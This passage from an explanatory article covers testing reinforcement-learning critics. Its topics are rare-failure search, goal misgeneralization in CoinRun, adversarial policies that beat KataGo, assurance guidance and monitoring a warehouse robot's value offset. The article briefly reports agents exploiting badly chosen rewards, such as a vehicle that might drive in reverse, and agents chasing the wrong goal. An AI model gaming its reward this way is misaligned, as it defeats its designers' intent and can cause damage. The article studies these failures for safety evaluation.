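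The check also can't reveal a badly chosen reward, because the estimate and the return both use it. The vehicle loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. A mission with 24 unsafe steps breaks a safety requirement but scores only 0.4 less than one with 20. Imrie and colleagues also describe a vehicle that might maximise its reward by always driving in reverse, which could damage its cargo. They recommend tests that measure unsafe behaviour without relying on the reward.

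### Rare failures

Suppose a robot normally earns a return of 100, but one episode in 1,000 ends in an accident and a return of −1,000. Its true average return is 98.9. A critic that ignores accidents predicts 100, which is only 1.1 too high, and a test of 300 episodes has a 74% chance of containing no accident. Even a correct prediction of 98.9 would not reveal the risk, because a robot that earns 98.9 every time has the same average. Plotting the returns would reveal an accident only if one occurred during the test.

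There is a simple limit on what a test without failures can prove. If the failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This rule gives the earlier figure of 299 episodes for an event that happens in 1% of episodes. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes.

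*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a learned search for such failures. One of the agents it tested controlled a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the formula above, a random test needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent needed for training. In random tests of 50 versions of the agent, 36 never fell, so the tests couldn't show which of those was safest.

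Their search works as follows:

1. Record the starting states and falls of earlier versions of the agent, which fall more often.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of a fall from the starting state and the version of the agent.
3. Draw many possible starting states and run the final agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability. Repeat until it falls.

The search typically found a fall after 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, it found a crash after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

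The same predictor can help estimate how often failures happen. The tester picks dangerous starting states more often and corrects for this with importance weights. For example, a state with a predicted failure probability of 1% is ten times as likely to be picked as an equally common one with 0.01%, and a failure there counts a tenth as much. The humanoid test needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability.

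The predictor is itself a value function, for an opponent that receives a reward of 1 when the agent fails. Only its relative predictions matter, so doubling all of them would change nothing. The main risk is that the search may miss kinds of failure that the final agent has but earlier versions didn't.

Formal verification can cover states that no test has reached. As *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes it, a solver takes a trained policy and a safety property, then finds a counterexample, proves a guarantee or lists the unsafe regions.

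### Changed conditions

An offset near zero is evidence only about the conditions tested. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a video game where the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

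The critic had also learned to value the wrong thing. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. On the training levels, a high estimate near the wall would match the returns because the coin was always there. With the coin elsewhere, the same estimate could be followed by a return of zero. An offset test on levels with the coin moved could therefore have exposed the error.

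Even if the critic were accurate in the new conditions, that would not guarantee that the actor would choose good actions. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right regardless of the critic's estimates.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but variety in training doesn't always prevent it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on randomly generated grid worlds still pursued the wrong goal. Methods that chose training levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return were more robust, but not in every case. A tester should therefore change conditions such as load, lighting or layout one at a time, and report the returns and the offset for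 each.

### Opponents that exploit the critic's errors

If the worst errors occur only when an opponent deliberately sets them up, random tests will rarely find them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and part of its network predicts whether it will win. The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which made KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs can beat the attacking program, which defeats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

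In the games it lost, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before its stones were captured. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, those estimates were about 0.99 too high. Its predictions were much more accurate in games against itself, so a test on such games wouldn't have revealed the problem. A position's value depends on the opponent, so the same predictions could be right if KataGo played itself from those positions and neither side would play the capture.

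More search made KataGo harder to beat, but with 10 million search steps per move it still lost 36 of 50 games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences against newly trained attackers.

| Defence | KataGo's or its replacement's search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
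| Training on known attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new trick and needed only 6% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Defending against a fixed attack was much easier. After training on the known positions, KataGo never lost to the original attacker.

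Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reduced an attacking program's success rate from 70% to 24% with a network that combines two designs, but a newly trained attacker might succeed more often. If an agent will face competitors or fraudsters, a tester should train a new attacker against the final version and check the critic's estimates in the games the agent loses.

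### What assurance guidelines ask for

No assurance guideline or standard appears to require developers to compare a critic's estimates with realised returns. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out six stages for building a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning. Their example uses an actor-critic method to control a vehicle, but they test only the vehicle's behaviour.

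According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for measurable limits on generalisation error in its guidance on machine learning in aircraft, along with tests against formal requirements and evidence of stable behaviour across all intended operating conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) adds that applicants must show they have covered those conditions without gaps, for example by dividing the range of conditions into small cells and checking each one. Neither paper's summary of the guidance mentions a test of value estimates.

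This makes sense if only the actor flies the aircraft. If a critic decides when to hand over control, its estimates also affect how the aircraft behaves, and the general requirements would presumably apply to it.

Research on performance guarantees comes closer to such a check. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) recommends measuring Bellman errors on held-out data, checking coverage before deployment, and monitoring an upper bound on how far each episode's policy falls short of the best one. These guarantees depend on assumptions that often fail for deep networks, and the value error can be large even when the Bellman error is small.

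### An acceptance report

A useful acceptance report uses a tolerance chosen before the test, based on the decision the estimates will affect. Suppose a warehouse robot can call a person to finish a delivery, for a return of 60 after paying for the person's time. The robot calls when the critic's estimate of the return from continuing alone is below 60. If that estimate is 5 too high, the robot may continue when the true value is as low as 55, losing up to 5. If the estimate is 5 too low, the robot may call unnecessarily, which can also lose up to 5.

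The company accepts an average error of up to +5, or down to −10 because unnecessary calls are safer. This tolerance applies to states with estimates between 50 and 70, where errors are most likely to change the decision. The whole confidence interval has to lie within it. The results might look like this:

| Item | Result | Requirement | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Same checkpoint, discount and rewards as in training; exploration noise and calls for help off; episodes run past the time limit | All match the critic's target | Yes |
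| Episodes | 400 new ones in the warehouse where the robot will work | 400 | Yes |
| Average return | 82 (95% interval 80 to 84) | At least 75 | Yes |
| Offset in all states | +1.0 (−0.2 to +2.2) | None | – |
| Offset for estimates of 50 to 70 | +3.0 (0.0 to +6.0), from 144 episodes | −10 to +5 | Not shown |
| Spread of value errors for estimates of 50 to 70 | Standard deviation of 4, so about 4% of errors exceed +10 | At most 10% exceed +10 | Yes |
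| Worst of five areas, the loading ramp | +9 (99% interval +0.8 to +17.2), from 36 episodes | −10 to +5 | Not shown |
| Collisions | None in 400 episodes, so the rate is below 0.75% | Below 0.1% | Not shown |

The interval for the ramp is wider because the tester examined five areas and reported the worst. The spread comes from repeated continuations.

The robot isn't ready to deploy, even though the overall offset looks excellent. The company could raise the calling threshold from 60 to 63 to correct for the average error, and have the robot always call for help on the ramp. The company would then need to run a new test. If the correction is right, another 400 episodes should give an offset near zero with an interval of about ±3, well within the tolerance.

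Showing that the robot meets the collision requirement would take about 3,000 episodes without a collision. The company could collect them in a staged release, with a person walking beside the robot at first, and count every collision the person has to prevent. A search for rare failures in simulation could start earlier and might prevent a real accident.

If the company planned to ship only the actor, the report could include the offset as background, without a tolerance.

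### Monitoring the offset after release

After release, the operator can store each estimate and subtract the return once it is known. The average difference, or offset, helps to explain changes in performance. If the average return falls from 82 to 72 because orders become harder, an accurate critic's estimates fall too, and the offset stays the same. If the return falls because of a worn wheel that the critic has no information about, the offset rises by 10. The operator should track the returns as well.

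Imrie and colleagues also recommend logging erroneous behaviour, including the sequence of states leading up to each failure, which an average offset can't provide.

Delayed returns can distort the offset. Suppose 80% of deliveries succeed, success is worth 1, and a perfect critic estimates 0.8 at the start of each delivery. The company records successes the same day but waits a week before recording a failure, in case a missing parcel turns up. After one day, every recorded delivery is a success, so the critic's estimate appears 0.2 too low. The operator can avoid this by grouping deliveries by start date and waiting until every delivery in a group has a result, but any warning then comes a week late.

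Interventions cause a similar error. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 deliveries something goes wrong and the robot calls a person, who completes the delivery. Without help, all 200 would have failed. If the operator counts them as successes, the average return is 1 and the offset is −0.2. Leaving them out also gives −0.2, because they are the only deliveries that would have failed.

If failures are harmless, the robot can ignore a random tenth of its alarms, and the operator can count each delivery with an ignored alarm ten times. On average, 20 failures are then counted as 200, which gives an estimated success rate of 80% and an offset of zero. If failures are dangerous, the operator can recreate the situations that triggered alarms in a simulator and let the robot continue there without help.

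Training the critic on returns that include human help would also bring the offset back to zero. But in this example the critic would then estimate 1 in every state, so the robot could no longer use its estimates to decide when to call for help.
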